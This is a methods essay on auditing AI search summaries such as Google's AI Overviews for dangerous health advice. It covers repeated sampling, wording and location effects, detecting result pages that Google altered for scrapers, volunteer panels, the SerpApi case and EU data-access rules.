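Suppose one in five of Google's AI summaries for a warfarin query leaves out the bleeding risk. An auditor who sends the query once has a 20% chance of seeing the omission. With ten independent attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once rises to 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). It takes 14 attempts to pass 95%.

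Repeating queries also shows whether errors are concentrated in some queries or spread across all of them. If 20% of all answers to 100 queries are dangerous, the same 20 queries may always get a dangerous answer, or every query may get one a fifth of the time. One attempt at each query would find about 20 dangerous answers either way, but ten attempts at each would find dangerous answers for 20 queries in the first case and about 89 in the second. The share of queries that get at least one dangerous answer can therefore grow with the number of attempts, which is another reason to report it alongside the share of answers that are dangerous.

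Repeated attempts at the same query may not be fully independent. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) sent 10,000 queries to Reddit Answers, an AI search feature on the discussion site Reddit, three times each, about five hours apart. They kept the intervals short because new posts would also change the answers over days or weeks. For queries from large communities, 41.8% of pairs of answers used the same posts, and 89.6% of those pairs had nearly identical text. When the posts differed, the text was nearly identical in only one of 8,657 pairs. Almost all of the variation therefore came from differences in which posts the system retrieved.

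The best evidence that AI Overviews can change the substance of their answers comes from yes-or-no questions. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) took such questions from chatbot logs and used a model to classify each answer as yes, no or mixed. When they repeated the queries five minutes later, the classification changed for 17% of queries in one series and 11% in another. One overview stated that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, and five minutes later another stated that it does. Some of the changes may be the model's classification errors, and the questions were not specifically about health, but an answer about combining two drugs could hurt someone if it switched between yes and no.

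The number of runs an auditor needs depends on what they want to know. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions that called for a list, a fifth of them about health. They ran each question on each engine 50 times for Germany and 50 times for the United States. Two answers to the same question named a different first item 32% of the time. A hurried reader given a list of things to do after a poisoning may act on the first item alone.

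Eight runs were almost always enough to identify the most frequent first item if it led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points. If the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs were enough only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time. Answers were more stable for questions the researchers had written themselves than for questions from existing collections. An audit with expert-written questions may therefore make a search engine look more stable than it is for ordinary users, and Busch-Geertsema and colleagues point out that a stable answer can still be wrong.

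### Testing every combination

An auditor can vary the query, its wording, the locale (the country, place and language settings), the date and the run. A crossed design tests every combination. With 50 queries, three wordings of each, four locales, three dates and five runs, the auditor would collect 9,000 answers.

Suppose an auditor finds dangerous errors in 2% of answers to English queries from the United States and 7% of answers to Spanish queries from Mexico. The cause could be the language or the country. Testing both languages in both countries separates them, as in this invented example:

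| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2% | 6% |
| Mexico | 3% | 7% |

Switching to Spanish raises the rate by four percentage points in either country, while moving to Mexico raises it by only one, so language matters more than country. If the rate for Spanish in Mexico had been 2%, the problem would have been specific to Spanish speakers in the United States. An auditor who started from English in the United States and changed only one factor at a time would not have tested Spanish in Mexico, and so could not have ruled this out.

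Paired controls, which count only the difference beyond the noise, also work for generated answers. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues calculate this difference as a penalty:

penalty = (S_AA + S_BB)/2 − S_AB.

S_AA and S_BB are the average similarities between repeated answers within settings A and B, and S_AB is the average similarity between answers from different settings. Suppose the average similarity between repeated answers is 0.70 in the United States and 0.66 in Germany, and the average similarity between American and German answers is 0.65. The penalty is then only 0.03.

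Differences between individual questions accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how stable answers were, while topic, engine and country together accounted for less than 5%. Switching between Germany and the United States had little effect on average, but it reduced stability by more than 0.10 on at least one engine for about one question in six. A few typical queries are therefore a poor guide to the rest, even within one topic.

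### Adding a question mark

A query variant is a differently worded query with the same intent. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested very small changes in wording. They used two measures of overlap to compare the pages that Google's results cited before and after the changes.

Jaccard similarity compares two lists of cited pages by dividing the number of pages on both lists by the total number of distinct pages across them. If two overviews cite eight pages each and share four, the score is 4/12, or 0.33. The order of the pages doesn't affect the score.

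Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more weight to the top of the list. It compares the top one, the top two, the top three and so on:

RBO = (1 − p)(A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …).

Here A₁ is 1 if the lists have the same first page and 0 if they don't, A₂ is the share of the top two pages that the lists have in common, and p sets how quickly the weights shrink. Both measures run from 0 to 1. If two lists are identical except that the first two pages have swapped places, their Jaccard similarity is 1. Their RBO is 0.9 with p = 0.9, which Grossman and colleagues used, but 0.7 with p = 0.7, which Busch-Geertsema and colleagues used. RBO scores from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

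Grossman and colleagues first sent 100 queries twice at the same moment from each combination of two devices (mobile and desktop) and two cities (Austin and Newark). They then made cosmetic edits to 200 other queries. In 100 of these they changed a contraction, such as "what is" to "what's". In 50 they changed an abbreviation, such as "United States" to "U.S.", and in the other 50 they added or removed a question mark. These are the average RBO scores:

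| What differed | AI Overview sources | Ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| City | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Device | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Device and city | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Cosmetic edit to the query | 0.49 | 0.74 |

Sources changed more in AI Overviews than in ordinary results in every comparison. A cosmetic edit to the query lowered the overlap in sources by 29% for overviews and 14% for ordinary results. Part of this drop could come from the choice of queries, because the overlap score of 0.69 for identical queries comes from the first 100. Sending the 200 unedited queries twice would have given a better baseline. The device mattered more than the city, partly because overviews cited more pages on mobile. An auditor who tests only on a desktop may therefore miss what most phone users see.

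When an overview's sources changed more, its text usually did too (the two kinds of similarity had a correlation of 0.62). But Grossman and colleagues did not check whether any answer became less accurate, and two overviews could cite entirely different hospital websites and still give the same correct advice.

Wording also affects whether a summary appears. Grossman and colleagues had a model turn 1,000 questions into keywords, such as "first cell phone call" for "when was the first cell phone call made". The questions triggered an overview 86.2% of the time, and the keywords 76.5%. Because each pair covered the same information, this is better evidence that wording matters than a comparison of unrelated questions and fragments. The same approach works for wordings that convey an expectation, like the safe and unsafe versions that Hu and colleagues tested.

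### Similar meaning is not the same advice

Comparing the meaning of answers seems more useful than comparing their sources. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked two chatbot models 15 questions about bird flu, such as whether thoroughly cooked meat from infected poultry is safe. They asked each question 30 times, then 30 times in each of five rewordings. Software converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the average similarity was between 0.93 and 0.97.

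These scores suggest that most answers covered the same topics in different words. They are weaker evidence that the advice never changed. The researchers rescaled the scores so that two unrelated texts score 0.5, not 0. A long answer can also keep nearly the same score when a crucial detail changes, such as when an answer about poultry omits "thoroughly cooked".

GPT-5 scored higher for consistency across rewordings than across repeats of the same question, but Dalla Pria and colleagues averaged the 30 answers to each rewording before comparing them. Averaging removes most of the run-to-run variation, so the higher score doesn't mean that rewording made the answers more consistent. Averaging would also hide one dangerous answer among 29 safe ones. The rewordings added instructions such as "think step by step", which few people would type into a search engine, and the study did not measure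 accuracy.

### Where summaries appear and whose sources they cite

People in some countries won't see dangerous summaries because the search engine shows no summaries there. In 2024, AI Overviews were available in 7 countries. When Aral and colleagues repeated their queries in 2025, overviews appeared in 229 of the 243 countries and territories tested. In most of those places, they appeared for 55% to 70% of queries, but the share was only 7.4% in Iceland and 8.3% in Somalia. France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba had none.

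All the queries were in English, so the figure for Iceland doesn't apply to searches in Icelandic. Aral and colleagues tested the United States and six other countries in late August and early September 2025, and the rest between mid-October and mid-November. A difference between the United States and Norway could therefore reflect a change Google made between the two periods.

Zha and Chang looked at whose institutions the summaries cite. They took the ten most popular searches on each of 12 health topics and sent all 120 to Google in English, with the location set to each of 11 countries. For four of the countries, they also sent translations. A source counted as local if its web address had the country's ending, such as .sg for Singapore:

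| Country | Local sources, English queries | Local sources, translated queries |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 48.2% | – |
| United Kingdom | 41.3% | – |
| United States | 33.7% | – |
| Canada | 27.7% | – |
| Japan | 16.6% | 57.5% |
| Singapore | 11.5% | 40.2% |
| Norway | 8.5% | – |
| Malaysia | 4.6% | 42.1% |
| South Korea | 2.7% | 36.4% |
| India | 2.3% | – |
| Nigeria | 0.2% | – |

The comparison between languages is the strongest part of the study, because the country and the questions stay the same. In South Korea, translating the queries raised the share of local sources more than 13-fold. Besides English, the study used only Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so the translated queries for Malaysia were presumably in Chinese rather than Malay, the official language.

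The comparison between countries is less precise. For example, a Nigerian hospital with a .com address doesn't count as local. A separate rule for the United States counts government and university sites and a few major clinics as local.

Citing a foreign source is not in itself an error. The Mayo Clinic's description of high blood pressure is as useful in Lagos as in Minnesota, but an American page may recommend a medicine under a name that Nigerian pharmacies don't use. Zha and Chang did not measure medical accuracy, so their data don't show whether answers with fewer local sources are more dangerous.

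They also compared Google with Baidu. Google showed a summary for about 90% of queries on common conditions but only about 42% of those on traditional Chinese medicine, where Baidu showed summaries more often than Google did. Baidu's answers were more supportive of these treatments and contained clearer safety warnings. But the Google answers were in English for users in the United States and the Baidu answers were in Chinese for users in China, so the company, language and country all differed. Comparing Baidu with Google's answers to the Chinese queries from Singapore would at least have held the language constant.

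### The caveats change most between languages

Google's suicide-helpline box appeared reliably for English searches in India but rarely for Hindi ones. The closest evidence on the content of health answers is about chatbot models. *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) put 426 questions to four models in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. Another model, GPT-4o, split each answer into parts and compared them with the English version.

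The direct answer to the question was inconsistent with the English answer in 15% to 38% of cases, depending on the model and language. The range was 60% to 86% for advice about individual circumstances, such as who should be careful with a treatment, and 43% to 83% for advice to consult a professional or follow public health recommendations. An auditor who compares only the first sentence across languages would therefore miss most of the differences, including omitted warnings.

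"Inconsistent" here covers partial agreement and missing parts as well as contradictions. Some differences may also come from the translations, since native speakers found only 84% of a sample of the Turkish questions satisfactory. The models are now old. Schlicht and colleagues also did not assess which version of an answer was correct, so the English one could be wrong.

### Declared location and network location

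Auditors can specify a location in the request or use a server in the place they are studying. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, tested the two methods separately on ChatGPT and Gemini. They wrote 300 questions on subjects such as health care, insurance and dining, and sent each twice in every setting to measure noise. Their index is the overlap in cited websites between identical requests minus the overlap between locations, so 0 means location has no effect.

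ChatGPT's answers changed with the declared location, down to the city. For "near me" questions, the index was 0.14 between two American cities and 0.28 between cities in different countries. Changing the network location had no effect. Gemini's answers changed with the country of the network but not with the declared coordinates, and the index was 0.43 for "near me" questions. Between New York and Los Angeles, the index was 0.00.

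Gemini's sources also differed between countries for questions unrelated to location, such as the best robot vacuum (0.23). A health query that mentions no place could be affected in the same way. To check whether the passage of time explained the differences, Chen and Koudas repeated the test from their own connection three days later and found almost no change.

The researchers used small models through the companies' programming interfaces, so the results don't show how AI Overviews determine location. They do show that an auditor who sets the location to ten countries but sends every query from one server could collect ten sets of answers for the same country. Before a large audit, auditors can check which settings affect the answers by sending a few queries and changing one setting at a time.

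### When the answer should change

Some advice should differ between countries. An auditor therefore has to decide, before collecting any answers, which parts of the advice should change and which should stay the same. For the United States and the United Kingdom, the list might look like this (the queries are invented):

| Query | Should differ | Should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| child swallowed bleach who to call | The number to call | Do not make the child vomit |
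| carbon monoxide alarm going off | The emergency numbers | Get everyone out into fresh air |
| took too many acetaminophen | The drug's usual name, which is paracetamol in the UK | Get help now, even without symptoms |

An answer that gives the American poison control number in both the United States and Britain is consistent but useless to a British parent, and a measure that rewards similarity would count it as a success. The advice about vomiting should appear in both countries, because no difference in guidelines could justify leaving it out of one.

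A Spanish speaker in Texas needs the American number, while someone searching with the same words in Madrid needs Spain's, so it would be wrong to judge both answers against a translated American answer key.

### Different text every day

Many of the trending queries that Xu and colleagues collected came up again on later days, giving 17,867 pairs of consecutive searches. In 95.9% of pairs, Google showed an overview both times or neither time. When it showed one both times, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of cited pages in only 0.24%.

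The 95.9% agreement overstates how stable overviews are, because most trending queries never produce one. If overviews appeared for 13.7% of these searches, as in the full dataset, chance alone would give about 76% agreement. At that rate, 95.9% agreement would mean that about a quarter of the pairs with at least one overview had one on only one of the two days. An auditor who checks a dangerous answer a day later and finds no overview can't conclude that Google removed it.

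Several studies have measured how much the cited pages change:

| Study | Time between searches | Queries | Jaccard similarity of cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grossman and colleagues | None | Mixed benchmark | 0.66 |
| Xu and colleagues | One or more days | Trending searches | 0.16 |
| Kirsten and colleagues | About two months | Mixed, including politics and products | 0.18 |

The similarity did not fall steadily with time, probably because the queries differed. Sources for trending queries probably change quickly because many of these queries are about the news. Zha and Chang, by contrast, repeated their health queries during May 2026 and found that the answers were often identical and otherwise differed only slightly. Because the two results differ so much, auditors should measure run-to-run variation for their own queries.

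The sources cited by chatbots with search also change over time. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) tracked which pages within a website three of these chatbots cited most often over 90 days. Within a two-week period, between 63% and 67% of the variation in citations was repeatable. Ten weeks later, that share had fallen to 29% for Gemini, 14% for ChatGPT and zero for Perplexity.

None of these figures measures whether medical advice became safer or more dangerous. Kirsten and colleagues found that the answers covered largely the same topics after two months, even though most of the links had changed. But two answers can cover the same topics and reach opposite conclusions. A better method is to record the advice itself. For the carbon monoxide query, clinicians could note whether each summary tells the user to leave, tells them to call for help and explains that the gas has no smell. Changes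 in the text matter much less if all three points are present every time.

Some errors last only a few hours. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner and got an overview in which Paul had already won. The only source cited for this was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. Overviews appeared for 12.7% of queries that had been trending for more than five days and 4.8% of newer ones, so an audit of emergency information will get different results early and late in the emergency.

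### Following a fixed panel of queries

An auditor can check whether answers are getting safer by sending the same set of queries at regular intervals. This keeps the mix of questions constant and lets the auditor compare the answers to each query over time.

Suppose a panel of 500 queries produces 30 dangerous answers in January and 20 in June. If 12 queries changed from dangerous to safe and 2 from safe to dangerous, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. If 25 improved and 15 got worse, the total would also fall by 10, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 15% of the time. Auditors therefore need to publish the number of changes in each direction as well as the totals.

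Run-to-run variation causes many of these changes. If a query has a constant 20% chance of a dangerous answer and is run once per round, it will appear to improve or get worse in 32% of comparisons between rounds (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Running each query several times per round makes real changes easier to detect, though large changes need less data. Aral and colleagues used only 74 queries to find a rise in Covid summaries from 1% to 66%, but chance can't plausibly explain a rise that large.

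Even a real improvement may have several causes. Oumi's accuracy figure for AI Overviews rose from 85% to 91% between two rounds of testing, during which Google changed the model, but two rounds aren't enough to separate the model's effect from that of other changes. With monthly rounds, a model update would probably appear as a sudden change across many topics. If the only queries that improved were a few that a newspaper had just published, a targeted fix would be more likely. Auditors can test for targeted fixes by keeping half of the query panel secret and comparing its results with those of the published half.

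Google may also respond to an error by removing the summary. If summaries disappear for the 20 riskiest queries in the panel, the error rate per summary will fall even though no answer has improved. The auditor should report the share of queries that trigger a summary and the number of dangerous answers per query alongside the error rate per summary.

The grading has to stay constant too. An auditor who switches to a new model grader partway through should use it to regrade the saved answers from every round. However, the grading should reflect changes in medical guidelines, because an answer that was correct in January may be dangerous in June if the advice has changed. The panel of queries also becomes outdated as new products and medicines appear. The auditor can add queries in each round, but should calculate the trend only from queries that were in every round.

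## Collecting the answers that users see

Auditors calculate error rates from the pages they save, which may differ from the pages users saw. They can collect pages with their own software, buy them from a search-data company, record them in volunteers' browsers or ask the search engine for its logs.

| Source of the pages | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's own software | Any query, as often as needed, under fixed conditions | Personalised pages, and what people do with the answers |
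| Paid search-data service | Many queries and places with little work | Often, how the service made each request and which ones failed |
| Volunteers' browsers | Pages that people really saw, and their clicks | Rare emergencies, and searches that volunteers keep private |
| The search engine's logs | Queries, summaries and clicks on a huge scale | Whether the advice was right, and what users did offline |

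Software is the best choice for testing how wording or location affects the answers because it can hold everything else constant. Volunteers' browsers are better for learning what people encounter. The company's logs could supply the missing traffic weights, but outsiders would have to trust the company's choice of which records to share.

### What to save

The software first has to find the summary. Google often changes the code of its results pages, so a program that looks for a fixed label in the code may stop finding summaries. The auditor would then record a trigger rate of zero while users still saw summaries. Xu and colleagues' software looked for the AI Overview icon and the words next to it, then clicked "Show more" to load the rest of the text.

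Auditors need both screenshots and the page code. The code preserves the links and the full text, but it can also contain text that users never see, such as the hidden overviews that Hu and colleagues found. Screenshots taken before and after expanding the summary show which text was visible.

For each saved page, the auditor should record the exact query, time, time zone, language, device, declared location and network location. The auditor should also log every failed request. Suppose software sends 1,000 queries, 100 requests fail, and 450 of the other 900 pages show a summary. The trigger rate is 50% for the pages received, but it could be from 45% to 55% for the full list. Treating the failures as pages without a summary would give 45%, the lowest possible figure.

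Auditors can fill gaps in their data by retrying failed queries. When Google presented a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software, Xu and colleagues put the query back in the queue, up to 20 times, without trying to bypass the test. An auditor who does this should log the number of attempts, because a page that arrives on the tenth attempt may be hours newer than the others.

Buying pages from a search-data service saves work but hides many of these details. In 2025, the search-data company Nozzle wrote that some major providers had failed for months or years to separate pages loaded with JavaScript from pages loaded without it. Pages loaded without JavaScript lacked Google's newer features, so an auditor using such data could have concluded that a feature was rare when the provider's software couldn't load it.

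Providers can also disagree about the same website. Schwartz (2026), in *Google More Successful In Blocking Scrapers & Tracking Tools*, quotes search consultant Glenn Gabe, who knew that one site had lost nearly all its Google visibility and then fully recovered. Ahrefs' data showed the recovery, Semrush's showed it late, and Sistrix's did not show it.

Estimates of website traffic vary even more. Pagadala (2026) found in *User First Intelligence* that two commercial platforms' estimates of monthly visits to the same pages differed by a factor of 7.5 to 27.1. However, the platforms agreed on which of two sections of the website got more visits in 60 of 66 comparisons. If search-volume estimates behave similarly, auditors can use them to rank queries by popularity but shouldn't treat them as counts.

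### Swapped results since September 2026

Rank trackers are companies that search Google automatically to record where their customers' websites appear. On September 13, 2026, requests to Google from one rank tracker, Nozzle, began failing in large numbers. From September 20, some of the requests that got through returned complete, normal-looking pages that lacked most of the usual websites. Nozzle's *Poisoned Google SERPs* describes the change (SERP stands for "search engine results page").

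On October 4, for example, a search for "white label local seo" returned companies that sell search marketing services. Three days later, the same search returned a steakhouse in Jackson Hole and a directory of county health departments, with no error message.

To detect altered pages, Nozzle listed each query's usual websites, those that appeared on at least 60% of its results pages between August 20 and September 9. It counted a page as altered if fewer than half of those websites appeared anywhere in the results. By this measure, Google had altered 22.6% of pages since September 13, compared with 0.28% before. The share peaked at 43.5% on September 30, fell to between 4% and 6% in mid-October, and was back up to 35.7% on October 21.

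Other published figures are lower or cover shorter periods. Ahrefs published its range in *An update on Google's poisoning of search results* (2026). AccuRanker is a Danish rank tracker.

| Company | Period | What it counted | Share altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozzle, first version | September 13 – October 9 | Usual top-ten websites missing, then back later | 8.0% |
| Nozzle, updated version | September 13 – October 21 | First or second page of results altered | 22.6% |
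| Ahrefs | Weeks before October 22 | Results from several data providers | 5–20% |
| AccuRanker | October 24 | First attempts on desktop, first page only | 40% |
| AccuRanker | Late October | First attempts, first page only | 4–6.5% |

Nozzle's figure rose from 8.0% to 22.6% largely because the update also counted the second page of results, which Google altered 1.5 times as often as the first. AI Overviews appear on the first page, so auditors need the rate for that page alone. Nozzle reports that three in five altered second pages followed a first page that looked fine. If Google altered a share x of first pages, the 22.6% total equals x + 0.6 × 1.5x, or 1.9x, so x is about 12%.

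None of these rates applies directly to an academic audit. Ahrefs' range depends on the data provider, and AccuRanker found that Google seemed to decide separately for each browser session whether to alter the page, so two simultaneous searches for the same words could return different pages. A university's software might receive many altered pages or none.

### What Google has said

*Google feeds rank trackers swapped results on 8% of pages, Nozzle finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google had made no public statement about the altered pages by October 19, and AccuRanker's article, updated later that month, also reports none. The evidence that Google is altering the pages on purpose is therefore indirect, but fairly strong. An ordinary ranking change would affect every session. Most of these changes also reversed within days, which ordinary ranking changes don't usually do.

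The motive is less clear. Schwartz (2026) suspects in *Third-Party Google Rank Tracking Not Fully Working Now* that Google is targeting AI companies' software and SerpApi, a company that sells search results, and that rank trackers are affected incidentally. On December 2, Montti (2026) connected the disruption in *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning* to new Google reports about its efforts to stop distillation, in which outsiders use a model's answers to train another model. This would explain why Google wants to hinder automated visitors, but it isn't confirmation from Google.

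The latest detailed rates are from late October, so it is unclear how many pages Google was altering in December. An auditor who starts collecting now should assume that Google may still be altering pages.

The pattern probably had little effect on earlier audits. AccuRanker found smaller rounds of it starting in late January 2026. From April to July, it was 7 to 10 times as common as in 2025, when it appeared in at most about 1 in 1,000 checks, so it would have affected no more than about 1% of pages. Xu and colleagues collected their data in March and April.

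Agnoli and colleagues sent the queries for the HealthBench audit on September 16–18, after Nozzle's requests began to fail but before the first swapped pages. But a related fault surged on September 16. Nozzle's *Google Plays Dumb* describes pages whose results matched only part of the query, such as results about the television series *Easy* for "easy strawberry jam". Until the end of September, this fault mostly affected the second page of results, so it may well not have affected the top five results that Agnoli and colleagues compared with the overviews' sources.

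### Did Google alter the AI summaries too?

The available evidence suggests that the alterations did not affect AI Overviews. AccuRanker reports that the overviews still appeared on altered pages and that only the ordinary results were different. In Nozzle's strawberry jam example, the overview still gave a jam recipe, but the links below it were about a television series.

But neither company checked whether the advice in the overviews matched what other users received. Nozzle's method wouldn't reveal a difference, because it looks for missing websites and overviews have no stable text to compare. An overview could stay on topic but lose a warning. An auditor could test for this by sending the same health queries several times each from affected sessions and from ordinary people's browsers, then asking clinicians to compare the advice without knowing where each answer came from.

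Even if the overviews are genuine, altered search results can distort comparisons between an overview and the links below it. Suppose Google altered 12% of the results pages in an audit like that of Xu and colleagues, and each altered page kept only 22% of its usual websites. The share of cited domains missing from the first page of results would rise from 29.8% to about 36%, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that Google had started citing more obscure sources.

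Altered pages can also create false differences between places. If an auditor collects American pages through one network and German pages through another, and Google distrusts only the second network and alters the pages it sends there, the German results will look worse for reasons unrelated to Germany. AccuRanker also reports that some pages did not match the requested location.

### Checking whether the pages are genuine

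An altered page harms an audit more than a refused request does because the software stores it as a normal result. Auditors can look for altered pages in several ways without trying to get around Google's defences.

Control queries have results that the auditor knows in advance. For example, a search for the exact name of a national poison control centre should return its official website. Since Google seems to treat a whole session the same way, the auditor can mix control queries with the test queries in each session and set aside every page from a session where a control returns the wrong result. One control may not be enough. If altered sessions still returned normal results for 40% of queries (an invented figure), a single control would miss 40% of those sessions, while three independent controls would miss about 6%.

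The auditor can also compare each page with earlier and later ones for the same query. AccuRanker treats a first page as altered if its top ten results include fewer than half of the websites from the day before and fewer than half of those from the day after. This works well for a query like "warfarin and ibuprofen", whose results change slowly, but badly for a flood warning, whose results should change from one day to the next.

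Auditors can use advertisements to check whether a results page matches the intended location. Nozzle has shown searches set to American English that returned ads for other countries, with prices in other currencies. If a page meant for Chicago shows prices in rupees, an auditor has good reason to doubt the rest of the page.

The most direct way to check whether the auditor's software collects what users see is to have people search by hand. Suppose volunteers in Chicago type 200 of the test queries on the same day that the software sends them from Chicago. If the volunteers get summaries for 140 queries and the software gets them for 90, the software isn't collecting what users see. If the totals are 140 and 134, the difference could easily be run-to-run variation. Two volunteers should enter some of the same queries as a control, to show how much results vary between users. A sample of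 200 is too small to compare rates of rare dangerous errors, but auditors can use it to compare more common features, such as advice to call for help.

An auditor should decide which pages to exclude before anyone grades the summaries. Otherwise, the auditor would be tempted to dismiss a surprisingly dangerous answer as a fake, or to keep it because it makes a good story. The auditor should publish the error rate with and without the excluded pages.

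If many requests or controls fail, the best response is to slow down, stop, or switch to volunteers. A crawler that disguises itself better might collect more pages, but the auditor would have even less reason to believe that those pages match what users see.

### What volunteers' browsers add

With consent, a browser extension can save results pages as volunteers see them. It can also run a fixed list of queries on each volunteer's computer, so that the auditor gets comparable pages from people with different search histories. However, running queries about suicide or overdose would add them to the volunteer's search history and might affect the ads and results they see later. Saved pages can contain names, addresses and account details, which the extension should remove before sending anything to the auditor.

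Panels can also record what people do after seeing an answer, which error rates don't measure. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 panel, people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

If 1,000 people see a summary that leaves out a vital warning, and every page linked below it includes the warning, then at Pew's rates 80 of them would open one of those pages, compared with 150 if there were no summary. A warning that appears only on a page the summary cites would reach about 10 people, because people click cited sources on about 1% of visits.

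Pew's comparison doesn't show that the summaries caused the difference, because summaries appear mostly for questions, and people may click less after asking a question even when no summary appears. Pew also checked for summaries a month after the original searches, so it must have put some visits in the wrong group.

A randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen avoids the first problem. Xu and colleagues report that in this experiment AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches without a click by 33%, and that users were no more satisfied with AI Overviews than without them. The fall from 15% to 8% in Pew's study is a 47% reduction. The studies measured clicks differently, but Pew's effect would be expected to be somewhat larger if the choice of queries explained part of it.

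Clicks are still a poor measure of reliance. Someone who reads a summary and closes the page may have followed the advice, distrusted it or phoned a doctor. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* (Wardle, Urbani and Wang, 2025) investigated the reasoning behind such choices. In the summer and autumn of 2024, the researchers watched 27 people think aloud while searching for health information on Google, ChatGPT and Alexa. Each participant researched whether the herb St John's wort treats depression, then a question of their own.

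Participants were cautious about AI Overviews and frequently skipped them to read the ordinary results. This seems to conflict with the click data, but the interviews took place soon after Google launched the feature. The researchers also asked participants whether they trusted what they saw, which would make almost anyone more careful. With 27 participants, the study is too small to estimate how many people rely on overviews.

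The study is more useful for what it shows about the searches. One participant asked whether to take two antibiotic pills after missing one, and another asked whether a jellyfish sting needed hospital treatment. A wrong answer to either question could do real harm. Participants also often used ChatGPT despite doubting its sources, so a survey of trust in AI answers could understate how much people use them.

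A stronger study would combine these methods. Volunteers would save their health searches for a month, clinicians would grade the summaries, and the researchers would ask each volunteer soon afterwards what they had done. This could show how often a dangerous error leads to a dangerous decision. The researchers would need a plan to warn volunteers quickly if a clinician found a serious error.

### Google's suit against SerpApi

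Auditors who collect pages automatically also have to consider the law. The most closely watched American case is Google's suit against SerpApi under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted works. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) describes how SerpApi sends Google automated searches disguised as those of ordinary users and sells the results.

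On July 20, 2026, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's complaint against SerpApi, permanently in the case of the claim over ordinary search results. *Court tosses Google's DMCA suit against scraper SerpApi* (Stan, 2026) summarises the decision as a ruling that search results are public facts. Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* gives a narrower reason, which is that Google had not plausibly alleged that its anti-scraping system operated with the copyright owners' authority.

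Google tried to fix this in August by adding its content licensing terms to the complaint (Southern, 2026, *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*). On November 9, the judge dismissed what remained. She gave Google 21 days, until November 30, to amend the complaint again (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*).

These rulings help SerpApi, but they don't give auditors general permission to scrape Google, because they concern only one argument under one American law. Google's terms of service also restrict automated access, and other countries have their own rules on computer misuse, databases and personal data. The rulings also don't require Google to send automated visitors the same pages as everyone else, so auditors may collect answers that users don't see.

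### Asking for the data under European law

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act also gives researchers two ways to obtain data from very large platforms and search engines, including Google Search and Bing.

The first route is for data that isn't public. Researchers apply through a national regulator, which for Google is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The project must also help people understand systemic risks in the EU, which include serious harm to public health and to physical or mental well-being. The company can ask the regulator to amend a request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security. This route opened in October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect.

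The second covers publicly accessible data. It is open to more people, including researchers at non-profit organisations, and doesn't require the same vetting. A patient charity in the EU might therefore qualify.

There is a good case that Article 40 covers AI summaries, although it doesn't mention them. The Act defines a search engine as a service that returns results "in any format", and an AI Overview is part of the results page. In March 2024, the Commission also asked Google and Microsoft how they were handling the risks of generative AI in their search engines, including false information.

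The vetted route is a safer choice than the public-data route for getting records of what users saw. Google writes a new summary for each search, so there may be no public page where anyone else could find the same text. Google could therefore argue that the summary was never publicly accessible, although anyone can get a similar one by searching.

An auditor could ask for a random sample of German searches about medicines, poisons and household emergencies, along with the summary Google showed for each search and a record of whether the user expanded it. The Commission's rules list examples of data that researchers can request, including records of what individual users were shown and the results of tests on new features. To protect privacy, the auditor could ask for rare queries to be grouped rather than given word for word, with the number of searches in each group. Those numbers would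 provide the traffic weights that outside audits lack.

The auditor would still need to check that Google's sample was complete. Volunteers could help by letting the auditor look for their searches in the data. If volunteers had saved 500 summaries that should be in Google's records and 60 were missing, the auditor would know that something had gone wrong with the selection.

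## Reporting dangerous errors to companies and the public

An auditor who finds a summary that could kill someone has a strong reason to tell the search company immediately. But the company needs the query to check the problem, and it can then turn off the summary for that query without fixing the underlying fault. Users who word the question differently would still get the dangerous advice, and the auditor could no longer use the original query to test whether the answers had improved. For example, Google removed two liver-test overviews, but similar queries still produced them.

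### What carries over from software security

Researchers who find security holes in software often follow a practice called coordinated disclosure. They tell the company privately, then publish the details once the company has released a fix or a set deadline has passed. Secrecy keeps attackers from using the hole before users can install the update, and the deadline gives the company a reason to hurry.

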